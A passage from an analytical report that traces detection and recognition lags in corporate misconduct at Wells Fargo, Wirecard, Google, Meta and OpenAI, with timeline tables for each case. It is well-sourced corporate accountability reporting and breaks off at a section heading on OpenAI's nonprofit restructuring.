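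The city of Los Angeles sued Wells Fargo on May 4, 2015. OCC examiners then reviewed the bank's sales practices, and by the end of June they had issued five formal demands for correction. On September 8, 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to the OCC, the federal consumer protection bureau and Los Angeles. Regulators said that employees might have opened as many as two million accounts without permission. The bank had fired about 5,300 people for sales violations since 2011, a number its own directors learned from the settlement. Sixteen months earlier, managers had told the board's risk committee of 230 dismissals.

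*One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called investigations like the directors' only nominally independent. The directors had an interest in blaming managers for keeping them uninformed. Later accounts support the directors' date for when the trouble began, though. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020) dates the misconduct from 2002 to 2016, and Courthouse News reported that the bank acknowledged executives had known of it as early as 2002.

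| Wells Fargo | |
|---|---|
| Onset | 2002: Colorado staff issue debit cards without consent |
| Insider knowledge | Summer 2002: the bank's investigators establish this |
| First outside signal | 2010: Guitron and a colleague describe the practice in a federal lawsuit |
| Public recognition | May 2015: Los Angeles sues and the national press reports it |
| Confirmation | September 8, 2016: settlement with federal regulators and the city |
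| Detection lag | About 8 years |
| Recognition lag | About 5 years |
| Channel | A fired employee, then a journalist, then a city's lawsuit |

Two of these dates are arguable. Judges in unemployment insurance cases were criticizing the bank's sales incentives by 2004, so a few outsiders had seen traces of the problem much earlier. Counting the Los Angeles Times investigation as public recognition would shorten the recognition lag by 16 months. The table does not list the OCC's knowledge in 2010 as an outside signal, because OCC examiners had routine access to the bank's reports and kept what they read confidential.

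### Wirecard and its critics

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments for online merchants. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. Much of its reported profit came from countries where it had no license of its own. It said it passed customers there to partner companies, which paid its share of the fees into accounts that a trustee held for it.

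The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in April 2015, in a series by the reporter Dan McCrum. In February 2016 a group of short sellers, who bet that a company's share price will fall, published a report accusing the company of fraud and money laundering. Wirecard denied the accusations, and the German financial regulator, BaFin, investigated the short sellers for market manipulation.

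Stronger evidence came from inside Wirecard in 2018, when staff in Singapore told Pav Gill, the company's senior lawyer there, that colleagues were forging contracts and inflating revenue. Gill called in an outside law firm, whose early findings supported the staff's claims. Wirecard forced him out that autumn, but he took documents with him, and these reached McCrum. The Financial Times published the allegations on January 30, 2019. Wirecard denied them, and its shares fell sharply.

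On February 18, 2019, BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, citing a threat to market confidence. Investors could see from the ban that the authorities believed Wirecard. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against McCrum, a colleague and several short sellers. It had some reason to be suspicious, because short sellers profit from bad news whether or not it is true, and some seemed to have traded just before articles appeared. An outside law firm later found no evidence that the newspaper had colluded with short sellers, and prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters in September 2020. BaFin had also asked Germany's private accounting watchdog to examine Wirecard's books in February 2019, but the watchdog had published no findings when the company collapsed.

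### Why a special audit succeeded where routine audits had failed

The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, including those for 2018, which it signed three months after the Singapore allegations. In October 2019 the Financial Times published internal documents suggesting that the company had invented customers and profits. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired a second firm, KPMG, for a special audit. On April 28, 2020, KPMG reported that it could not verify the revenue Wirecard claimed from its partner business for 2016 to 2018, or confirm about €1 billion in cash.

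A routine audit checks whether a company's accounts, taken as a whole, are free of serious error. Auditors can't check every transaction, so they test samples and rely on documents from the company and others. At Wirecard, the trustee supplied confirmations that the money existed. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had accepted such papers without asking the Singapore bank directly about the accounts. EY replied that this was an elaborate fraud involving several parties, designed to deceive investors and auditors. Asking the bank directly is a standard precaution against forged confirmations. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies for two years.

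KPMG had the narrower task of checking whether this particular business and its money existed. It therefore asked for the underlying bank statements and payment records, and when Wirecard and its partners failed to produce them, it reported that failure as a finding. It also knew where to look because the Financial Times had already published documents about the suspect customers and partners. KPMG's six months of work followed more than four years of reporting by journalists, and would probably have taken longer without that reporting.

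It was EY, not KPMG, that proved the money was missing, in June 2020, during its routine audit of the 2019 accounts. By then Wirecard was claiming that €1.9 billion was held in two banks in the Philippines. EY checked with the banks, which said that the documents were false. So the type of audit mattered less than whether the auditor asked a specific question of someone outside the company's control. Similarly, the OCC's general examinations of Wells Fargo missed the problem for five years, but a review confined to sales practices found serious weaknesses within weeks. It did so even though some managers were still playing down the scale of the misconduct, as the bank later admitted.

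Wirecard announced on June 22, 2020, that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later. Its former chief executive, Markus Braun, went on trial in December 2022 and denied wrongdoing.

| Wirecard | |
|---|---|
| Onset | 2015: the first year for which prosecutors allege false accounts |
| Insider knowledge | Spring 2018: Gill's inquiry in Singapore |
| First outside signal | April 2015: the Financial Times questions the accounts |
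| Public recognition | January–February 2019: the forgery allegations, Wirecard's denial and BaFin's ban |
| Confirmation | June 22, 2020: Wirecard's announcement |
| Detection lag | Close to zero |
| Recognition lag | About 45 months |
| Channel | Journalists and short sellers, then a whistleblower's documents, then a special audit |

The detection lag is short only if the 2015 articles count as evidence. They raised doubts about the balance sheet but did not show that anyone had invented revenue. If only the Singapore documents count, the detection lag grows to between three and four years and the recognition lag almost disappears. Either way, nearly 17 months passed between the publication of those documents and the company's admission, during which investors could still buy the shares relying on approved accounts.

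## Google's undisclosed projects and Facebook's internal research

Whistleblowers at Wells Fargo and Wirecard acted largely alone. At Google and Facebook, thousands of employees could read each other's plans and findings on internal mailing lists and message boards, and many had joined because they believed in the company's stated purpose. eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* reports that Google adopted "don't be evil" as part of its code of conduct in 2000. Facebook said its mission was to bring the world closer together. Both statements are as broad as Merck's philosophy, so the dates below are based on narrower ones.

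### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 to use machine learning to find vehicles and other objects in drone footage, because its analysts could not keep up with the volume of video. That summer the project's staff looked for commercial partners. Google joined without announcing it. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had tried to conceal the contract behind a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, and that many observers recalled that Google had disavowed military work.

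In late February 2018, someone described the project on an internal mailing list, and an argument spread through the company. About a week later, on March 6, the technology site Gizmodo published the first public report, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Their sources were not authorized to speak about the project. Google told the reporters that it was supplying open-source software for use on unclassified data, that the software flagged images for a human to review, and that the work was "for non-offensive uses only". Google also confirmed its role to Fortune that day (Vanian, 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*).

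Thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract and about a dozen resigned, according to The Intercept (2018). The petition asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize, and enforce" a clear policy (Gray, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, 2018). On June 1 Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019, and it then published a set of AI principles. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), summarizes the commitments as no weapons, no surveillance systems of certain kinds, and no technologies that undermine human rights.

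People can disagree about whether Maven was a gap between Google's mission and its conduct. The petitioners thought it contradicted the company's core values, but an employee could think that helping analysts sort video was compatible with not being evil. A discrepancy over money is easier to establish. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google told its staff Maven was "only" a $9 million project, but leaks then showed that executives saw the potential for $250 million a year. That discrepancy came out within three months of the first article.

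### Dragonfly

While employees were protesting against Maven, another Google team was building a search app for China that would block websites and search terms about human rights, democracy, religion and peaceful protest. Google had announced in 2010 that it would no longer censor its Chinese search results, and had redirected users in mainland China to its Hong Kong site.

Work on the app, code-named Dragonfly, began in spring 2017 and sped up after Pichai met a senior Chinese official that December. Google had already demonstrated the app to the Chinese government when The Intercept revealed the project on August 1, 2018, citing internal documents and people familiar with the plans. At that point, a finished version could have launched in six to nine months.

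Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees reportedly knew about Dragonfly, so most of the staff learned of it from the press. About 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. In September Google's chief privacy officer acknowledged to a Senate committee that the project existed, and in July 2019 another executive told senators that Google had terminated it.

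Google had been working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine, for about a year when it made its June 2018 promise about human rights. The company might have argued that its AI principles didn't cover a search engine. But the project was still secret, so nobody outside Google could ask about this for another two months.

### The pledge against weapons

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons, from its public principles. Bloomberg reported the deletion the same day. Its reporters had seen the old wording in screenshots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). When they asked for comment, Google sent them a new blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. Bicheno (2025) observed in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*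 that the post did not draw attention to the deletion. By the next day other news organizations had reported it, including AFP in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

The old list had still been online a week earlier, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*, so outsiders needed a few days at most to find the change. xAI's change of legal status was just as public but went unreported for about a year. Google's change was probably noticed sooner because journalists remembered where the pledge had come from and had the old text to hand, while few people had reason to search Nevada's corporate records.

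Google did not reverse the change after it was detected. In 2026 it went ahead with a new Pentagon deal despite strong employee opposition, and Fortune (2026) reported concern that automation was reducing headcounts and making protests like the one in 2018 harder to mount. The deal also shows why the date of a deletion matters, since critics could have tested the contract against the pledge if it had still been in force.

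| Google | Project Maven | Dragonfly | Weapons pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Second half of 2017: Google joins the project | Spring 2017: work begins | February 4, 2025, or a few days earlier: Google deletes the pledge |
| Insider knowledge | 2017 among those involved; late February 2018 among staff generally | Spring 2017 among those involved | By the date of the deletion |
| First outside signal | March 6, 2018: Gizmodo's report | August 1, 2018: report based on leaked documents | The new text itself |
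| Public recognition | March 2018 | August 2018 | February 4–5, 2025 |
| Confirmation | March 6, 2018: Google's statement | September 2018: testimony to the Senate | February 4, 2025: Google's reply to Bloomberg |
| Detection lag | 2 to 8 months | About 16 months | A few days at most |
| Recognition lag | Almost none | Less than a month | Almost none |
| Channel | Employees, then a journalist | Leaked documents, then a journalist | Journalists comparing two public texts |

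### Facebook's research on Instagram

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012. From 2019 its own researchers used focus groups, diaries and surveys to study how the app affected teenagers, and posted results on the company's internal message board. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". In 2020 a presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited the research.

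In public, the company described its effects on mental health more favorably. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that the research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". In August, two senators asked for the internal research. Facebook replied with a six-page letter that omitted it, saying that it kept such work confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff.

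The Wall Street Journal published the findings on September 14, 2021, in a series called the Facebook Files. Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021), in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, described five presentations over 18 months. They also interviewed the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who had visited Facebook's headquarters in January 2020 to discuss teenagers and social media. Haidt did not recall anyone suggesting that the company had internal research showing a problem.

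The Journal's source was Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on election misinformation rather than on Instagram's teenage users. Before leaving Facebook in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from its internal network. She also took them to the US securities regulator, a step that gave her some legal protection. She identified herself on television on October 3.

The one-in-three figure covers only girls who already had body image problems. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of the British and 6% of the Americans traced those thoughts to Instagram. These were the teenagers' own explanations, which can't establish that the app was the cause. Facebook's researchers told the Journal that some of the studies were small and that causes were unclear, and they had found that most teenagers could manage the effects. Facebook later pointed out that for 11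 of the 12 problems on one slide, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

Mosseri told the Journal that he was "very proud of this research" and did not mean to diminish the issues. But the uncertainty in the studies doesn't explain why Facebook left them out of its reply to the senators, since it could have released them with the same caveats. Facebook had also been willing to act on weak evidence when doing so would make it look good. In a test, hiding the count of "likes" on posts had not measurably improved teenagers' well-being, but executives argued to Zuckerberg that parents and the press would welcome the feature, and the company launched it in May 2021.

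Price (2021) recorded in *WSJ Report* that CNBC covered the story that day. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook knows just how much Instagram is hurting youth* (2021) also covered it that day and reported that senators were asking for answers.

### What the lawsuits brought out

State attorneys general opened an investigation after the Journal's reports, and 29 states sued Meta together in 2023. School districts and families sued separately. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant internal documents from the other, a process called discovery. The public may still have to wait to see them, because companies ask the court to keep the documents under seal and lawyers black out passages in court filings that quote them.

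One such passage became readable on November 21, 2025, in a brief that school districts had filed against Meta and other companies. It described Project Mercury, a study that Meta began in late 2019, according to Newsio. Meta's scientists, working with the survey firm Nielsen, found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the results, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. They also allege that executives told lawmakers the company could not reliably measure whether its products harmed teenage girls, according to Firstpost.

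Meta denies burying the result. ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research* reports Meta's position that the method was flawed. Participants knew they had quit Facebook, and people who expect to feel better without it may report feeling better for that reason alone. According to LegalReader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study was a pilot intended to overcome this effect, but it failed to do so, and "that is the reason this study did not continue".

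This is a real difficulty, since there is no placebo for quitting Facebook. If Meta's executives sincerely thought the pilot had failed, they could have told lawmakers in good faith that they had no reliable measurement. The dispute therefore depends on what staff believed when they stopped the work. The study also covered Facebook users in general, so it can't confirm what the earlier slides suggested about girls on Instagram.

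Meta told the BBC in 2018 that wanting a product to be addictive entered into its design "at no stage". In 2021 a senator asked Antigone Davis, its head of safety, whether its business model depended on holding more people's attention for longer. She replied that this was "not actually how we build our products". But *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), the school districts' brief in the lawsuits, quotes Mosseri describing a suggestion from Zuckerberg that the time teenagers spent should be "our top goal in 2017". Such a target is hard to reconcile with Davis's answer, though it doesn't prove that Meta intended to addict anyone, and the districts' lawyers chose the quotations.

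The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on June 29, rejected Meta's request for judgment without a trial in the states' case. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited two emails about problematic use that employees had sent to Zuckerberg in 2019, and his later testimony that such use was a real issue for "a meaningful portion" of users. Meta argued that social media addiction is not an established diagnosis, so a denial of it could not be knowingly false. The judge thought a jury could reasonably read the denials in their everyday sense. She also refused to keep the material she cited under seal merely because it was confidential.

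Her order did not decide whether Meta had deceived anyone. The states had alleged that more than a hundred statements were deceptive, but neither side had given her the list. Meta argued that 62 of them were too vague or aspirational for anyone to rely on. In a narrower claim about statistics, the states alleged that Meta had publicized one measure of how common harmful experiences were while suppressing an internal survey with a conflicting result, according to MLex's *US state AGs push back on Meta arguments* (2025).

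In a separate case brought by New Mexico, a jury had already found in March 2026 that Meta violated state law thousands of times, with penalties of $375 million. The state had argued that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation. Meta disagrees with the verdict, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

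The states' own trial opened in Oakland on August 18. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had consistently put profit before safety, and Mosseri defended its record, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The parties settled on August 26, before Zuckerberg could testify. Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. Other cases continued, and in October Meta settled with a teenager during another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

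| Meta | Instagram research | Project Mercury (alleged) |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | March 2021: Zuckerberg describes only benefits to Congress | About 2020: Meta stops the study without publishing it |
| Insider knowledge | 2019: the first slides | About 2020 |
| First outside signal | September 14, 2021: the Journal's article | November 21, 2025: unredacted brief |
| Public recognition | September 2021 | November 2025 |
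| Confirmation | September 2021: Mosseri acknowledges the research; March 2026: New Mexico verdict, which Meta disputes | None: Meta accepts that it stopped the study but disputes the reason |
| Detection lag | 6 months, or about 2 years if silence from 2019 counts | About 5 years |
| Recognition lag | Almost none | A few days |
| Channel | An employee's copies, then journalists | Discovery in a lawsuit |

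### Whether open internal communication shortened the lags

Maven is the best evidence that internal openness sped up exposure. The few people who knew about the contract kept quiet for months, but the news reached the press about a week after it reached a large mailing list. Dragonfly, at the same company in the same year, stayed within a small group and remained secret for about 16 months. The two projects differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Exposure also requires an employee willing to disclose the information. Facebook's researchers posted a set of their Instagram slides in March 2020, where many colleagues could read them, but outsiders did not see them for 18 months. When Haugen decided to act, the openness of the network let her copy research from a part of the company where she had never worked.

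Both companies later restricted this openness. In 2019 Google discouraged political argument on its internal boards and cut its weekly staff meeting to once a month. Pichai complained that employees were sharing the discussions outside the company. In October 2021, weeks after the Journal's series began, Facebook told employees it was making some discussion groups about safety and elections private to reduce leaks.

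Despite these restrictions, staff wrote down what they found. Judge Gonzalez Rogers cites a 2023 Instagram presentation reporting that 56% of the teenagers surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media. The states obtained such evidence through discovery, as EPIC noted, and discovery is far slower than a leak. The restrictions also didn't silence Béjar, who went public in 2023, but he had already left the company.

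The 2026 settlement would create another route by giving an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal communications (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The auditor would report to a committee of state attorneys general. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes public summaries of the findings, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential.

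## OpenAI's exit agreements and its promise of computing power for safety

Pav Gill had left Wirecard and Frances Haugen had left Facebook by the time newspapers published the documents they took with them. Former employees are often the first to talk because the company can no longer fire them. But for years, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret. This conflicted with what OpenAI said about itself and made other gaps between its mission and its conduct harder to detect, including one over computing power it had publicly promised to safety research.

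### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. Its leaders had said publicly that they wanted outside scrutiny. In 2019 Greg Brockman, one of the founders, told the journalist Kelsey Piper that the governance of such technology was "something we really want broad input on". Five years later, Piper exposed the exit agreements on the news site Vox.

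Much of an OpenAI employee's pay comes as equity, a share in the ownership of the company, which vests once the employee has worked long enough to earn it. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that OpenAI's exit agreement banned departing employees from criticizing the company for life, and that even acknowledging the ban was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars and which most people assume a company cannot take back.

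OpenAI offered departing employees only equity they had already earned in exchange for signing, according to documents Vox published on May 22, 2024. A California employment lawyer called the threat to take that equity away "egregious and unusual". One letter gave people 60 days to sign or lose their equity, but in two cases the papers expired after seven days. When someone asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that this was true for everyone.

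One former employee declined to sign and looked for a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers, threatening instead to bar people who did not sign from tender offers, the occasional share sales that the company organizes. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so staff can usually sell them only in these sales. If barred, he would have kept his equity but might never have been able to sell it. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

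A court might not have enforced the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 online post, tried to count the people affected. One of them, who had gone on to work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, commented that lawyers had since called the whole agreement probably unenforceable. OpenAI also says that it never canceled anyone's vested equity. Still, Vox found that most of the former employees gave in to the threat. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, believed he had given up a huge sum of money by refusing to sign.

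### Five to seven years of secrecy

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision had been in place since 2019. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the lifelong ban on criticism to 2017 or earlier. Both dates can be right, because OpenAI was purely a nonprofit in 2017 and its employees had no equity to lose. Threatening equity became possible only when OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. One person who worked there in 2017 confirmed having had a non-disparagement agreement without any threat to equity.

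The terms stayed secret for so long because people who signed them could not warn employees who left later. Many current employees did not know what terms they would face when they left. Kokotajlo, who quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, could talk about the terms because he had not signed. Piper's first article appeared on May 17, 2024, in a week when both leaders of a prominent safety team had resigned and people were wondering why former staff said so little.

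OpenAI then took six days to abandon the terms. It first told Piper that it had never canceled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy, but when she asked whether it was one, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." On May 18 Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged the provision and apologized. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions at a staff meeting on May 22.

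The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were people with a mutual clause, under which the company had also promised not to disparage them. OpenAI said in a statement to Vox that the old language "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be".

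### What Altman and Kwon knew

In his apology Altman wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that "the team did catch this ~month ago" and took the blame for not catching it sooner. By Kwon's account, some people at headquarters knew about the problem in April 2024. An OpenAI representative was still holding a departing employee to a seven-day deadline that spring.

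The documents Vox published make it harder to believe that the executives were unaware. Kwon had signed a separation letter that set out the 60-day rule in plain language, and Lightcap had signed the non-disparagement agreement. A third document created the holding company for employees' equity. It let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and choose who could take part in tender offers. Altman provided all three signatures on its last page on April 10, 2023.

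The company wrote the same power into its founding documents four years after the practice began, so the threat was more than a leftover line in an old form. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

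According to Futurism, Altman told a staff meeting that he had known nothing of the clause, and Vox published the signed documents immediately afterward. Todor Markov, a researcher at OpenAI until 2024, said in a declaration for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor. He could testify to what Altman told the staff, but his evidence of what Altman knew seems to have been the same documents.

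### How the agreements delayed the discovery of other gaps

The secrecy of the terms probably misled outsiders more than the ban on criticism did. If people know that a company's former staff may not criticize it, they can disregard the lack of criticism. Outsiders did not know this about OpenAI, so the silence suggested that former employees had no serious complaints. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements. Its list included people who had gone on to evaluate AI models or advise governments on AI, jobs in which outsiders rely on them for candid judgments. Several people on the first version of the list replied that they had never signed.

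Outsiders learn of a gap that only insiders can see when one of those insiders decides to talk, and the agreements made talking much more expensive. The fired Wells Fargo employee could call the Los Angeles Times without risking millions of dollars. People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 about OpenAI's computing pledge insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. The agreements must therefore have delayed the detection of other gaps at OpenAI, though nobody can say by how much.

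The former employee at METR thought other pressures mattered more. Fear of losing money had never affected this person's decisions, and the clause had not seemed to cover reasonable, factual criticism. Ordinary confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle because they already forbade any criticism based on what someone had seen inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause added a restriction only on criticism based on public information. Researchers also worried that a company they criticized would stop working with them or treat their friends on its staff badly, and many wanted to be seen as neutral experts.

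An open letter published in June 2024, after the release, supports this view. In it, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements still prevented them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Ending the ban on criticism let former staff give their opinion of OpenAI without freeing them to reveal the evidence behind it.

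Even the release was hard to verify. The person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wanted to announce that they were free to speak, then noticed that the agreement still forbade mentioning that the ban had existed. They asked OpenAI's personnel department for permission and got it. Others may not have asked, and when *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared, only five people had publicly reported their release.

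### Anthropic's non-disparagement terms

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had used similar terms on a smaller scale. In mid-2024 a post on an online forum, citing private information, alleged that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum never to criticize it or mention the agreement. The post did not allege that Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity. A few current and former employees replied that they had no such agreement, and one who had left in June 2023 said they had not been offered one.

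Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, soon confirmed part of the allegation. The company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and into some employment contracts outside the United States. It had never tied them to vested equity. McCandlish conceded that using the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission. The company had been removing them since June 1, two weeks after Piper's first article. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

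A person who turns down severance loses nothing already earned, so the pressure to sign is weaker than it was at OpenAI. An employer may also have a fair reason to pay someone it has dismissed not to attack it in public. Neither is a reason to keep the agreement itself secret. McCandlish did not say when the practice began, but given Anthropic's age, outsiders can't have taken much more than three years to detect it.

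### The promise of 20% of computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Such research requires *compute*, the processing power of specialized chips, which a company also needs to train and run its products. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

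The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and on May 17 Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Holmes wrote in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company described this as folding them into its broader research arm.

On May 21, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. In it, Kahn (2024) cited about six sources familiar with the Superalignment team's work and reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those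 who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

His sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried to remove Altman and failed. The failed attempt left the team without the one leader who had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

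The first published figure came almost two years later, in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI. The team had received about 1 to 2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. The article's four sources for this had all worked on the team or closely with it, according to extracts in thezvi's commentary on the article, *OpenAI #16*. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better chips for profitable work, which OpenAI disputed. Leike told the New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that some employees stayed at OpenAI partly because of it.

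### What 20% meant

It is hard to say how far OpenAI fell short. The promise covered 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI acquired more chips. One of Kahn's sources complained that nobody had told the team how to spread this amount over the four years. If C is the computing those chips could do in one year, the source's three readings give the following amounts.

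| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 0.20C | 0.80C |
| 5% every year | 0.05C | 0.20C |
| 1–2% a year at first, most of it in the fourth year | 0.01C to 0.02C | 0.20C |

An allocation of 1 to 2% would be at most a tenth of what the first reading required and between a fifth and two-fifths of what the second required. Under the third, the team would have been on schedule. The New Yorker's figure seems to be a share of the compute OpenAI had at the time, rather than of the amount it had in July 2023. If the company had doubled its compute since then, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one, which is close to what the second reading required.

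These calculations interpret the wording about as favorably to OpenAI as possible. The third reading is hard to believe as a real plan, because the company disbanded the team in the first year and Murati reportedly considered the commitment unrealistic. Kahn's sources knew about the ambiguity and still thought OpenAI had broken its promise.

The wording also left open who would receive the compute. OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge. Many readers missed this. Within days, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI’s compute", omitting the cutoff date and the other teams.

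To check the promise, an outsider would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of it went to alignment research. OpenAI published neither number. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a research paper does not show what share of a company's chips the team was allowed to use. Even an auditor with full access would first have had to ask OpenAI what the 20% meant. OpenAI could have made the pledge checkable by defining the 20% and reporting the compute used each quarter.

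### The two timelines

The recognition date for the computing pledge depends on what counts as a response. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike within days. They thanked him and promised to "keep elevating" safety work but did not address his complaint about compute. OpenAI is not known to have responded on that subject until the New Yorker's article.

| OpenAI | Exit agreements | Computing pledge |
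|---|---|---|
| Onset | 2017 or earlier for the ban on criticism; 2019 for the threat to equity | Second half of 2023: the team receives far less than it expected |
| Insider knowledge | From the start among people who signed; by April 2024 among Kwon's staff | Second half of 2023, within the team |
| First outside signal | May 17, 2024, or shortly before: Kokotajlo's public remarks and Piper's article | May 17, 2024: Leike's posts |
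| Public recognition | May 18, 2024: Altman's apology | May 2024 if the reply to Leike counts; otherwise April 2026 |
| Confirmation | May 18–23, 2024: OpenAI acknowledges and withdraws the terms | None: OpenAI has not published the figures |
| Detection lag | About 5 years for the threat to equity, 7 or more for the ban | 5 to 10 months |
| Recognition lag | About a day | A few days, or about 23 months |
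| Channel | An employee who refused to sign, then a journalist with leaked documents | A departing team leader, then journalists with anonymous sources |

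## OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's computing pledge without figures the company never published, but the main steps in its change from a nonprofit laboratory into a company that investors can own were public when it took them. The dispute is over whether those steps broke a promise and when an attentive outsider should have noticed. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, had to decide the question of timing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the law gave him only a few years to sue.

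### From laboratory to public benefit corporation

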